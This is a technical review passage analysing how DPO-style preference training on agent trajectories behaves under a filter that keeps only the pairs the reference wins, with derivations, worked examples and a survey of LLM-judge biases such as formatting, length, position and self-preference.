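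*When and What to Teach* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides a version of the SFT comparison that FinTrace lacks, using a web agent. The team gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct a fixed sequence of tasks and counted how many it solved at the first attempt. Whenever it failed, GPT-4o tried the same task. If GPT-4o succeeded, the team trained the small model before the next task, either by SFT on GPT-4o's trajectory or by DPO with that trajectory as the chosen example and the failed attempt as the rejected one.

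In *Agentic-DPO*, Chen and Yuille (2026) also compared SFT with ETO, a form of DPO that contrasts whole successful trajectories with failed ones. They tested three sizes of Qwen3.5 on tasks including τ-bench retail, a set of simulated customer-service conversations.

| Benchmark and model | Before training | SFT | DPO on whole trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB (short web tasks), Qwen2.5-3B | 24.0% | 23.2% | 30.0% |
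| TimeWarp (longer web tasks), Qwen2.5-3B | 9.3% | 11.3% | 27.3% |
| τ-bench retail, Qwen3.5-2B | 12.5% | 18.0% | 28.5% |
| τ-bench retail, Qwen3.5-4B | 14.5% | 20.4% | 32.6% |
| τ-bench retail, Qwen3.5-9B | 16.5% | 21.7% | 20.9% |

These are rates of completed tasks, so they don't depend on whether a judge likes the style of an answer. DPO did clearly better than SFT in four of the five rows. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the SFT model received more updates than the DPO model, so a lack of examples doesn't explain its lower score. However, DPO used more than two and a half times as much computing power, partly because it trains on two trajectories instead of one. The results suggest that training on a model's own failures along with a stronger model's successes can work better than training on the successes alone, at least when the labels are reliable.

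Success checks also removed many bad references. In one MiniWoB run, Zhang and colleagues called GPT-4o 87 times, and 41 of the calls produced no usable trajectory. To catch such cases, Cao and colleagues relied on a judge that had no answer key.

On τ-bench, DPO helped the two smaller models but not the largest, which is the opposite of FinTrace's pattern, so size alone is unlikely to explain when the method works. Some of the difference may be due to chance. The 9B model's average of 20.9% has a standard deviation of 11.8 points across three training runs, which Chen and Yuille attribute to the high variance of learning from whole trajectories. Cao and colleagues' results have no comparable measure of variation, so another DPO run on the same pairs might give noticeably different figures, particularly at 8B.

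Chen and Yuille's own method compares single actions. At each step of an expert trajectory, the model proposes four next actions. The most likely one that differs from the expert's becomes the rejected example, and the expert's action becomes the chosen one. The 9B model trained this way completed 41.4% of the τ-bench tasks. Because both actions start from the same situation, training doesn't lower the probability of sensible steps that come after an early mistake. However, the method treats every departure from the expert as a mistake, even one that would have worked.

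The method also keeps an SFT term in the loss during preference training to stop the expert's actions from becoming less likely. On StableToolBench, a test of tool use, removing this term cut the 2B model's accuracy from 90.9% to 72.5%. FinTrace's DPO loss has no such term, so adding one would be a reasonable way to try to prevent the decline at 8B.

Format also had a large effect. Chen and Yuille rewrote the same actions in several formats so that the model would learn from the expert's decisions rather than its formatting. SFT on these rewritten examples alone raised the 2B model's StableToolBench accuracy from 57.1% to 83.4%, and preference training added only 7.5 points. On τ-bench, however, SFT with the rewritten examples brought the 9B model to only 23.8%, and preference training accounted for most of its gain.

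Agents can also learn to finish tasks when the judge has no reference trajectories. Agarwal and colleagues' safety training, in which a judge compares the model's own rollouts, raised the share of harmless tasks that Qwen3-4B-Thinking completed on one benchmark from 44% to 85%. They attribute the gain to the model no longer getting stuck in endless reasoning. But the reward combined the judge's preferences with penalties for malformed output and for turns longer than 400 tokens, and the length penalty alone would have discouraged endless reasoning.

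## What keeping only the reference's wins does to the training signal

Cao and colleagues drop the pairs that the rollout wins to get a clean preference signal, but this also changes what the model learns. A short calculation shows that the filter adds a reward for resembling the references, on top of what the judge rewards. Keeping those pairs, with the rollout labeled as preferred, would remove this extra reward.

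### What DPO would learn from unlimited data

Pan and colleagues worked out where DPO ends up if it trains to its optimum on unlimited data. They assume that the chosen answers to a prompt come from one distribution and the rejected answers from another, and that the two draws are independent. The trained model is then

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · [ P⁺(y) / P⁻(y) ]^(1/β)

Here π₀ is the starting model, and P⁺(y) and P⁻(y) are the frequencies of answer y on the chosen and rejected sides. The symbol ∝ means the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The formulas in this section apply to one prompt at a time, so they leave out the prompt x. If an answer is twice as common on the chosen side as on the rejected side, its probability before rescaling doubles at β = 1 and quadruples at β = 0.5. At β = 0.05, the value used for FinTrace, it is multiplied by about a million.

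The reference-wins filter breaks the independence assumption. A weak reference survives only if it faced an even weaker rollout, so the two sides of a pair depend on each other. A more general result by Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, covers this case. Take any two trajectories a and b, and let N(a, b) be the number of pairs in which a is the chosen one and b the rejected one. If u is the implicit reward of a minus that of b, these two trajectories contribute

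−N(a, b) · log σ(u) − N(b, a) · log σ(−u)

to the DPO loss. This is smallest when u = log[ N(a, b) / N(b, a) ]. Training therefore recovers the odds with which one trajectory beats the other in the dataset, whatever produced those odds. The result requires that a single score per trajectory can reproduce the odds for every pair at once. If no such scores exist, training finds the closest fit.

Once the implicit reward r is known, the trained model follows from it: π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β).

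### Three ways to label the same comparisons

Let p(y) be the probability that the reference writer produces trajectory y, and q(y) the probability that the model produces it as a rollout. The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- The reference writer and the model work independently.
- Either of them could have produced any of the trajectories.
- The judge prefers a to b with probability σ(s(a) − s(b)), where s is a score that depends only on the prompt and the trajectory. For now, it never declares a tie.
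- Data and training are unlimited.

The builders can turn pairs of rollouts and references into a dataset in three ways. They can skip the judge and always label the reference as chosen, apply the reference-wins filter and keep only the pairs where the judge prefers the reference, or keep every pair and label whichever trajectory the judge prefers as chosen.

| Dataset | How often a is chosen over b | Implicit reward |
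|---|---|---|
| Reference always chosen, no judge | p(a) · q(b) | log(p/q) |
| Reference-wins filter | p(a) · q(b) · σ(s(a) − s(b)) | log(p/q) + s |
| Both directions, label follows the verdict | [ p(a) · q(b) + p(b) · q(a) ] · σ(s(a) − s(b)) | s |

Without a judge, a is chosen over b only when the reference writer produced a and the model produced b, which has probability p(a)·q(b). Dividing this by the probability of the reverse case, p(b)·q(a), and taking the logarithm gives log[p(a)/q(a)] − log[p(b)/q(b)]. The implicit reward is therefore log(p/q), up to a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Pan and colleagues' formula gives the same result.

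The filter keeps a pair only when the judge prefers the reference, which multiplies the probability of one case by σ(s(a) − s(b)) and that of the other by σ(s(b) − s(a)). Since σ(t)/σ(−t) = e^t, this adds s(a) − s(b) to the logarithm of the ratio, and the implicit reward becomes log(p/q) + s.

When the judge's verdict sets the label, a can beat b either as the reference or as the rollout. The bracket in the table adds these two cases. Swapping a and b doesn't change the bracket, so it cancels from the ratio and leaves only s.

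The filtered dataset and the two-way dataset use the same judge and the same comparisons. They differ only in that the filter deletes the cases where the rollout wins, so this deletion is the source of the log(p/q) term. A rollout win is evidence that something typical of the model can beat something typical of the reference writer. Deleting these cases removes much of the evidence against the reference writer's habits.

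Dropping ties doesn't have this effect if the chance of a tie depends on the two trajectories but not on which one is the reference, because it then multiplies both cases equally and cancels. Dropping the rollout's wins is also harmless when p and q are the same, as when one model writes both answers, because log(p/q) is then 0 for every trajectory.

### An example with one habit

Suppose trajectories come in two equally good styles, A and B. The references use B 80% of the time and the rollouts use it 20% of the time. Out of 100 comparisons, on average 64 will have a B reference and an A rollout, 4 will have an A reference and a B rollout, and 32 will have the same style on both sides. Those 32 give no information about style.

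If the judge picks at random, the filter keeps half of each group. That leaves 32 pairs in which B is chosen over A and 2 in which A is chosen over B, or odds of 16 to 1 for B. These odds come entirely from the two writers' habits, since the judge has no preference. Keeping both directions restores the 32 deleted pairs in which an A rollout won and the 2 in which a B rollout won. Each style is then chosen 34 times, so the model learns nothing about style.

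The starting model uses B 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4. Training multiplies these odds by the dataset's odds raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1, dataset odds of 16 to 1 move the model to 4 to 1, or 80% B, which is the references' rate. At β = 0.5, the same dataset odds move it to 64 to 1, or about 98.5% B.

| Judge | Dataset | Odds for B in the data | Share of B at β = 1 | Share of B at β = 0.5 |
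|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | Filter | 16 to 1 | 80% | 98.5% |
| Picks at random | Both directions | 1 to 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Favours B by 3 to 1 | Filter | 48 to 1 | 92% | 99.8% |
| Favours B by 3 to 1 | Both directions | 3 to 1 | 43% | 69% |
| Favours A by 3 to 1 | Filter | 16 to 3 | 57% | 88% |
| Favours A by 3 to 1 | Both directions | 1 to 3 | 8% | 3% |

A judge that favours B makes the filtered data more lopsided, because its bias multiplies the difference between the writers. In the last two rows, the judge is biased against style B, but the filtered dataset still teaches it. To prevent this, the judge would have to favour A by at least 16 to 1.

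Randomising the order of the two trajectories doesn't help with this problem. A judge that always picked the first response would then choose at random between the reference and the rollout, and the pairs the filter kept would reward only resemblance to the references.

### When habits compete with quality

The log(p/q) term can also be useful, because it rewards everything the reference writer does more often than the model, including giving correct and complete answers. If the references were correct 80% of the time and the rollouts 20%, the calculation for style B would apply unchanged to correctness. But the term weighs habits and strengths in the same way, by how much the two writers differ.

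Suppose the builders always choose the reference, without a judge. Suppose also that the references are correct 60% of the time and the rollouts 40%, and that correctness is independent of style. Training then favors correct answers over wrong ones by odds of 2.25 to 1, but it still favors style B over style A by 16 to 1. As a result, it prefers a wrong answer in style B to a correct answer in style A by about 7 to 1.

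A good judge can reverse this. If it prefers correct answers by 9 to 1 and ignores style, the filtered data favour the correct answer, but only by 20.25 to 16. Keeping the rollouts' wins as well would raise that ratio to 9 to 1. If the judge preferred correct answers by only 5 to 1, the filtered data would still favour the wrong answer in the familiar style.

Real trajectories show many habits, and the odds for independent habits multiply. Four habits as distinctive as style B would produce odds of about 65,000 to 1, while a judge that picks the better trajectory 99 times out of 100 adds odds of only 99 to 1. Over hundreds of tokens, small differences in wording, layout and the order of tool calls could outweigh even a very reliable judge's preferences.

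FinTrace takes its references from three models, which weakens this effect somewhat. If only Gemini has a habit, that habit appears in about a third of the references. The largest reward goes to habits that all three models share and the Qwen3 models lack.

### Why a small beta exaggerates the difference

If the rollouts come from the starting model, q equals π₀. Without a judge, the optimum at β = 1 is exactly p, so the model matches the reference writer. With a smaller β, the model overshoots the reference writer, as it did when it used style B more often than the references do.

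Pan and colleagues give a second description of the optimum that helps to explain this. It uses the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Without a judge, the trained model is the one that minimises

KL(π‖p) − KL(π‖q) + β · KL(π‖π₀)

The first term pulls the model towards the references and the second pushes it away from the rollouts. The third holds it near the starting model. When q equals π₀, the last two terms combine into −(1 − β) · KL(π‖π₀). At β = 0.05, the pull towards the starting model cancels only 5% of the push away from it. The filter adds the judge's score to the objective, so training also favours a high average s.

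Going past the references can be good or bad, depending on what the references do more often than the rollouts. Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen answers limits DPO, and that it is unreasonable to expect a trained model to do much better than those answers, but their formula allows it. If the references were correct 80% of the time and the rollouts 20%, a model at the optimum for β = 0.5 would be correct 98.5% of the time. Any other habit that appeared in 80% of the references and 20% of the rollouts would also rise to 98.5%.

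### Fresh rollouts and old ones

The optimum looks quite different if the model keeps producing new rollouts during training. Pan and colleagues showed that, in this case, DPO with a small β comes close to SFT on the chosen answers.

Their proof has two steps. The factor σ(r̂⁻ − r̂⁺) in the DPO gradient is close to ½ when the implicit rewards are small, so every pair gets about the same weight. What remains is a push up on the chosen answers and a push down on the rejected ones. On average, the push down cancels. If the answers come from the current model, the average of ∇log π(y) is

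Σ π(y) · ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Lowering the probability of everything the model says, in proportion to how often it says it, leaves the model where it was. Only the push towards the chosen answers survives, which is the SFT gradient. The next term in the approximation is a weak pull towards the starting model.

The style example shows why the age of the rollouts matters. Let m be the share of the current model's answers that are B. If B makes up a share c of a set of answers, raising their log-probabilities pushes the model's log-odds for B by c − m on average, and lowering them pushes the log-odds by the opposite amount. For the references, c is 0.8, so they contribute 0.8 − m.

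- **Fresh rollouts** contain a share m of B, so they contribute nothing. The total push is 0.8 − m, which falls to zero when the model reaches the references' rate of 80%.
- **Old rollouts** still contain 20% B, so they contribute −(0.2 − m). The total is 0.6, however often the model already uses B.

With old rollouts, only the factor σ(r̂⁻ − r̂⁺) can stop training from pushing the model further, and when β is small it does so late, so the model passes 80% and continues towards the more extreme optimum.

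Cao and colleagues generated their rollouts only once. At the start of DPO, the rollouts were still close to what the model would generate, so without a filter the training would have resembled further SFT on the references. That resemblance would have weakened as the model changed. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, DPO and continued SFT gave similar results, but the rejected answers were newly generated, so the experiments don't show what happens with old ones.

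The filter also changes the result for fresh rollouts. The rejected answers all lost to a reference, so they are no longer a typical sample of what the model writes, and their average push on the model is not zero. With a small β, it pushes the model to lose less often. This push vanishes if the judge picks at random, because the losing rollouts are then a typical sample. The rejected side of fresh pairs therefore provides a useful signal only if the judge's verdicts carry information.

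### When the labels are nearly certain

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that β stops controlling how far the model moves when one answer always wins. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 100% chance of winning requires an infinite difference in reward, so the optimal policy gives the losing answer zero probability, no matter how large β is.

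Such certainty is common when data are limited. If the true chance that a beats b is 80% but the pair appears only once, the win rate in the dataset is either 100% or 0%. With long trajectories, almost every pair appears only once. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed the effect with three possible answers and one comparison of each pair. The first answer beat the other two, and the second beat the third. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had moved almost all the probability to the first answer at every value of β they tried.

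This problem affects any DPO dataset in which pairs don't repeat, including one that keeps both directions. The filter makes it worse because the reference wins every remaining pair, so a model can fit all the labels by favouring any feature that identifies the reference's writer. If the dataset also kept the pairs the reference lost, a model that favoured that writer's style would get those pairs wrong.

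Suppose the references use a phrase 99% of the time and the rollouts use it 1% of the time. Only the rollout will contain the phrase in about one of every 10,000 comparisons. A dataset of a few thousand pairs will probably contain no such case, so the phrase will look like a perfect sign of quality, even if the judge picks at random.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a different loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO), which trains the chosen answer's log-ratio to exceed the rejected one's by a target of 1/(2β), or 10 at β = 0.05. The loss rises if the gap goes past the target, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. If two answers start out equally likely and one always wins, IPO gives the winner a probability of 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. DPO would give it 100% in both cases.

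IPO would limit how far a model moved towards style B, but the filtered data would still push it in that direction. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) also points out that IPO controls the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, not the probability of either one. Both answers can still become much less likely, as in update B of the worked example.

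### Which prompts get more weight

The filter also changes the mix of prompts. Each prompt contributes pairs in proportion to how often its reference wins. Suppose there are 1,000 hard prompts on which the reference wins 90% of comparisons, and 1,000 easy ones on which it wins 30%. The filter keeps about 900 hard pairs and 300 easy ones, so the hard prompts go from half of the data to three quarters.

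The best argument for the filter is probably that it concentrates training on tasks where the model has something to learn and removes many of the pairs in which the reference is worse. Always choosing the reference would keep those pairs and teach the model to prefer the worse trajectory.

However, a reference can also win often because the judge is biased. In the style example, all the trajectories are equally good. With an unbiased judge, 50 of every 100 comparisons pass the filter, but with a judge that favours B by 3 to 1, 65 pass. If the judge has this bias only on some kinds of prompts, such as those that ask for an explanation, those prompts produce 30% more pairs even though the model is no weaker on them.

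All prompts share the same parameters, so what the model learns from one affects the others. If it could learn each prompt separately, the mix would not affect the optimum. Pukdee and colleagues show that the loss weights each comparison by how often it appears in the data. When the model can't fit every comparison, it fits the common ones best.

Ties matter here, although they cancelled out earlier. When a rollout is as good as its reference, declaring a tie removes a pair that could teach the model only the reference writer's habits. If the judge has to pick a winner, the filter keeps about half of these pairs. They make up a larger share of the kept data as the model improves and more of its rollouts match the references in quality.

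Prompts on which the model fails badly produce pairs whose rejected answer is obviously bad. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that if every rejected answer is like this, the model may learn preferences about format or when to refuse, but not subtle truthfulness. Pairs with an unfinished rollout carry the same risk.

### What the algebra leaves out

No real training run reaches the optimum described here. At that optimum, with β at 0.05, the odds in the style example would be about 3 × 10²³ to 1 for B. Cao and colleagues stopped after about six passes, long before the odds could become that extreme.

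We can predict the direction of training more reliably than where it ends up. At the first step every pair has equal weight, so the push towards B is the share of pairs that favour B minus the share that favour A. With a random judge, this is 0.6 for the filtered data and 0 for data that keep wins in both directions. With a judge that favours A by 3 to 1, the figures are about 0.37 and −0.34. Stopping early reduces how much the model picks up from the reference writer, but the filtered data push it towards B from the first step.

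Early stopping can help for another reason. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, show that a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher win rate. The loss covers only the recorded pairs, so an update can improve their ranking while moving probability to worse answers outside the dataset. They suggest this is why it can help to stop after a single pass, well before any sign of overfitting, and recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate instead of loss.

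Limited data also force the model to generalise from features of the trajectories, since it can't estimate p and q for each one. How well this works depends partly on which trajectories the dataset compares. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with what they call connectivity, which is high when the comparisons give good information about the differences that matter in use. In a synthetic experiment, they varied the rejected answers from very poor to very good. Connectivity was lower at both extremes, and accuracy was poor when connectivity was low. They also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of several real datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback. Pairs from HH-RLHF, which emphasises safety, gave larger differences in reward than pairs from SHP but had much lower connectivity to the test data. Accuracy was 74.0% with HH-RLHF and 78.4% with SHP. A filtered dataset compares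 references only with rollouts, so a model trained on it may be poor at choosing between two good trajectories.

The least realistic assumption is that either writer could have produced any trajectory. Two models rarely write the same several hundred tokens, and the sampling method can make some references impossible as rollouts. Cao and colleagues used top-p sampling at 0.95, which picks each token from only the most likely ones, up to a total probability of about 95%. If a reference contains an excluded token, q is 0 and log(p/q) is infinite. The starting model may also give the reference a tiny probability. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the implicit reward is poorly calibrated in such cases.

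If the two writers' outputs don't overlap, the odds in the filtered data don't depend on the judge's score s. Every reference beats every rollout it is paired with, whether the judge preferred it narrowly or overwhelmingly, and the verdicts affect only which pairs are kept. If the dataset included wins in both directions, the odds between a reference and a rollout would still follow s. The less the two writers overlap, the more the builders lose by discarding the rollout's wins.

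## How accurate the judge is, and what its errors become after filtering

The reference-wins filter depends on the judge to recognise when a reference is better than a rollout. Cao and colleagues checked their judges in three ways and got good results, but none of the checks tested that comparison.

### FinTrace's own checks

To choose references for the benchmark, a judge picked the best of three frontier models' attempts at each query. Financial experts also picked the best attempt for 100 of these queries, and their picks agreed with the judge's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If the three models won about equally often, a kappa of 0.89 means the experts and the judge agreed on about 93 of the 100 queries. The experts could also see a reference answer, which the filter's judge doesn't have.

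Six annotators scored 90 trajectories from three models, 30 for each of three metrics, without knowing which model had written them. Their agreement with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was measured by weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Kappa was 0.631 for the relevance of the tool calls, 0.720 for the quality of the final answer and 0.857 for the logic of the sequence. Sonnet's prompt included an expert-reviewed trajectory for comparison when it scored answer quality and logic, but not relevance. Agreement was lowest on relevance, though 30 trajectories are too few to tell whether the missing reference was the reason. The annotators also disagreed among themselves about answer quality, so some of the judge's apparent errors may be differences of opinion.

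DeepSeek-V4-Pro re-scored all 13 models on the benchmark, and the ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.989 and two swaps between neighbouring models. A judge could rank the models almost perfectly and still get many individual pairs wrong, because each model's score is an average over hundreds of queries, in which errors on single trajectories largely cancel. Three of the nine metrics also come from formulas, so they stay the same whichever judge is used.

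In the filter, the judge compares a frontier model's trajectory with one from a much smaller model. Some comparisons are easy, such as when the rollout never reaches an answer. In others, both answers may be wrong, and the judge has to decide which is worse without an answer key. Experts could test the judge's accuracy directly and fairly cheaply by comparing a few hundred references and rollouts themselves, without knowing which was which. Without such a test, the best evidence comes from tests of other judges.

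### Tests on agent trajectories

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents Plan-RewardBench, a test that resembles the filter's task. It has 1,171 pairs of tool-using trajectories, with both trajectories in a pair responding to the same request. Three models scored the trajectories to establish which was better, and a separate pairwise check had to confirm the result. The judges under test then compared every pair in both orders.

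The best judge, Qwen-Plus, was right 70.0% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy varied widely by task. GPT-5 got 83.9% on easy single-turn planning but only 45.8% on hard multi-turn planning. Accuracy also fell sharply with input length, and several judges did worse than chance on inputs over 32,000 tokens. A FinTrace reference can have 16,384 tokens and a rollout 28,000, so the longest comparisons would exceed that length.

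These figures probably understate how well FinTrace's judge does, because Wang and colleagues chose many of the worse trajectories for being hard to tell from good ones, and they didn't test Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judges they did test often preferred needless tool calls to a direct answer, which they call "effort bias". These judges also gave credit for retries that merely repeated a failed call, and for completing a plan after the user had changed the request. In FinTrace, effort bias would favour whichever trajectory called more tools.

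*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha et al., 2026) compared six judges with a program that checks a planned series of tool calls against a known solution. The program scores the choice of tools, the structure of their parameters, their order and how much of the request they cover. On hard queries, when the judges couldn't see the solution, their agreement with the program was about 77% to 82% for four of the five models whose plans they assessed. Larger judges did little better than smaller ones. Combining all six gave 79.5%, against 79.8% for the best single judge, which suggests that they were making the same mistakes. The prompt caused some of these mistakes by telling the judges to give full marks by default. Changing the default to half marks raised agreement by 4 to 6 points for the two weakest models' plans, but by no more than 1 point for the three strongest models'.

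Showing the judges the correct solution sometimes lowered agreement, by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly because they marked down plans that used a different but equally good order. In a follow-up on hard queries, Gemini did no worse with a solution from an unrelated task, so it seems to have penalised departures from whatever solution it saw. The filter is less prone to this problem because its prompt doesn't tell the judge which trajectory is the reference.

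A judge's instructions also affect which faults it detects. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted single faults into correct customer-service trajectories. In 200 cases the fault left the final reply unchanged, as when an agent issued a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. A 14-billion-parameter judge told to check each step caught all 200 and flagged none of 100 correct trajectories. The same model was worse at separating faulty trajectories from correct ones when it was given every step but told to assess only the reply. However, the judge with the step-by-step instruction missed most of the invented promises that Mohammadi had added to replies. FinTrace's judge is given every step, but its prompt lists general criteria and has no instruction to check each step.

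Builders can run a similar test on their own references. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) damages a copy of a reference, for example by changing its numbers or dropping its last sentences, and asks the judge which version is better, so the correct verdict is known without human labels. A compressed 7-billion-parameter Qwen model preferred the undamaged English text 81.5% of the time, but when shown each pair in both orders, it gave the same verdict for only 63% of the pairs. KC used ten references per language. The method also includes nine ways to damage an agent's trajectory, such as inserting a call to a tool that doesn't exist, but KC reports no results for them.

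Such a test would show whether a judge detects known faults, but it would reveal little about the judge's style preferences because both versions come from the same writer.

### Formatting, length and position

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured taste more directly, using pairs of answers whose correct verdict was always a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the version named in the table minus the share for the other version. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means the judge always chose the named version.

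| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Markdown may make an answer easier to read, but that doesn't fully explain the scores. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it at least 73% of the time. Asking Claude Sonnet 4 to reason step by step before its verdict reduced its score from 0.68 to 0.49. If FinTrace's references use more headings and tables than the rollouts, a bias of this size could decide many close comparisons, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 is newer and may behave differently.

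Answer length affects judges differently. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter answers, while small judges can be very sensitive to length. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used a model to lengthen the worse answer in each pair, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's error rate from 24.9% to 58.5%. Cutting those answers back to about their original length lowered the error rate to 24.6%.

Lai and colleagues also rewrote wrong answers to exploit several other biases, such as favoring novel information. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer in 74.7% of the resulting pairs, and Doubao-Seed-1.6 in 20.4%. Ordinary error rates would be much lower, because the researchers kept only pairs for which another model had chosen the wrong answer in both presentation orders. Still, the gap shows that error rates can depend heavily on the choice of judge.

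Soumik found almost no position bias, with scores of at most 0.04. That seems to conflict with *BayesJudge*, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second answer. The difference may arise because Soumik showed the judges two identical answers, which makes a tie the obvious verdict. A small average bias can also hide many verdicts that depend on order. In KC's English test, swapping the order changed 37% of the verdicts, but most of the changes cancelled out, so the undamaged text won only 7 percentage points more often in one order than in the other.

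### Self-preference

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 filters FinTrace's preference pairs, it never judges its own answers, but about a third of the references come from the related Claude Opus 4.6. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) distinguishes a judge's preference for models in its own family from a preference for its own answers, and cites earlier work that found family bias even after adjusting for quality.

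Several recent results suggest that judges favour their own outputs. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked medical answers that included their own. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether judges simply prefer text they find predictable. It compared a judge's own outputs with equally predictable ones from other models, using a ratio that would be 1 without self-preference. The ratio was 1.48 on a coding benchmark but only 1.03 on a medical one. For coding outputs that the judge recognised as its own, it was 1.88.

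The main objection is that a judge may have good reason to prefer its own answer, or may be unable to assess the question. A model that gets a hard problem wrong is likely to find its own wrong answer convincing, and might find another model's similar mistake just as convincing. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from a similarly capable model, and counts only the difference as self-preference.

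Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style altogether. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then all ten scored the selections from 1 to 7. Seven scored their own selections higher on average. However, some models' selections also scored well with most other judges. After controlling for this and for each judge's strictness, and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points.

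They then told the judges which model had made each selection, sometimes falsely. Judges scored selections 0.43 points higher when these were labeled as their own than when they were labeled as another model's, regardless of which model had actually made them. The effect on overall scores for research proposals was smaller.

This label effect shouldn't arise in FinTrace, where the judge sees only "Response A" and "Response B", unless a trajectory names the model that wrote it. The judge might still recognize a model by its style, and Chae and colleagues' study can't rule this out because they deliberately removed that clue. There is a hint of self-preference and family preference in FinTrace's benchmark, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored its own answers. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaced Sonnet as the judge, the two Claude models' scores for factual correctness fell by about 0.7 points, more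 than any other model's, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.4 and 0.44 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro may instead be giving lower scores for something in the Claude models' answers. Cao and colleagues report no self-enhancement bias, but they tested for it by checking whether the DeepSeek judge favored DeepSeek's own model.

If Sonnet does favour Opus, more of Opus's weaker references would pass the filter, and a larger share of the chosen trajectories would show Opus's habits.

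### How many kept pairs are correct

A judge's accuracy is not the same as the accuracy of the filtered dataset. Let g be the share of comparisons in which the reference is truly better, and let a be the share of verdicts that are right. Suppose for now that there are no ties and that the judge is equally accurate whichever trajectory is better. The filter keeps a correct pair when the reference is better and the judge sees it, and a wrong pair when the rollout is better and the judge misses it. The share of kept pairs that are correct is therefore

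g·a / [ g·a + (1 − g)·(1 − a) ]

It is reasonable to start by assuming that the judge is 80% accurate. In *ParaAgent* (2026), a judge agreed with human labels on 81% to 89% of yes-or-no verdicts about 100 trajectories, but the judges on Plan-RewardBench did worse. The filter keeps a pair only when the judge prefers the reference. If the reference is better in 60 of 100 comparisons, a filter using an 80% accurate judge keeps 48 correct pairs and 8 wrong ones, so about 86% of the kept pairs are correct. If the model improves until the reference is better in only 20, the filter keeps 16 correct pairs and 16 wrong ones.

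| Reference truly better | Correct pairs with a 70% accurate judge | 80% accurate | 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of comparisons | 90% | 94% | 97% |
| 60% | 78% | 86% | 93% |
| 40% | 61% | 73% | 86% |
| 20% | 37% | 50% | 69% |

FinTrace is probably near the top of the table, because its references come from much stronger models than its rollouts. Builders who repeat the procedure with an improved model but the same references move down the table, and may also move left, because a smaller difference in quality is harder to judge.

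In the bottom row, the filter discards the more accurate labels. With 80% accuracy, the judge prefers the rollout in 68 of 100 comparisons and is right in 64 of them. If the builders kept those 68 pairs and used the rollout as the chosen example, 94% would be labeled correctly, compared with 50% of the pairs they actually keep.

Letting the judge declare a tie raises the share of kept pairs that are correct, if it does so when it is unsure. A bias towards the references lowers that share. Suppose the filter keeps only the pairs where the judge prefers the reference. If the judge is right 80% of the time whichever trajectory is better, 86% of the kept pairs are correct when the reference is better in 60% of comparisons, and 50% are correct when it is better in 20%. If the judge is instead right 90% of the time when the reference is better and 70% of the time when the rollout is better, its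 average accuracy across the two cases is still 80%, but the shares fall to 82% and 43%.

A correct pair can still have a wrong answer on the chosen side, because the calculation asks only which trajectory is better.

### Random and systematic errors

Random errors mostly weaken the training signal. The first DPO step pushes towards better trajectories in proportion to the share of correct pairs minus the share of wrong ones. This difference is 0.71 when 86% of pairs are correct and 0 when half are.

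Random errors also create accidental patterns, but these matter less as the dataset grows, whereas a systematic bias stays as strong. Suppose that in each of 5,000 pairs, exactly one trajectory uses headings. If headings have nothing to do with the label, the number of pairs where that trajectory is chosen and the number where it is rejected will typically differ by about 70 through chance. If the judge's bias toward headings produces a 55 to 45 split, the difference is 500. With four times as many pairs, the chance difference only doubles, to about 140, while the difference caused by bias grows to 2,000.

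The filter prevents some of this cancellation because every wrong pair it keeps has the reference on the chosen side. So in the earlier example, the kept pairs favoured the references' style even when the judge picked at random.

Mislabeled pairs can also become more influential during training, because DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks against their label. As the model gets better at ranking trajectories, a growing share of those pairs are mislabeled.

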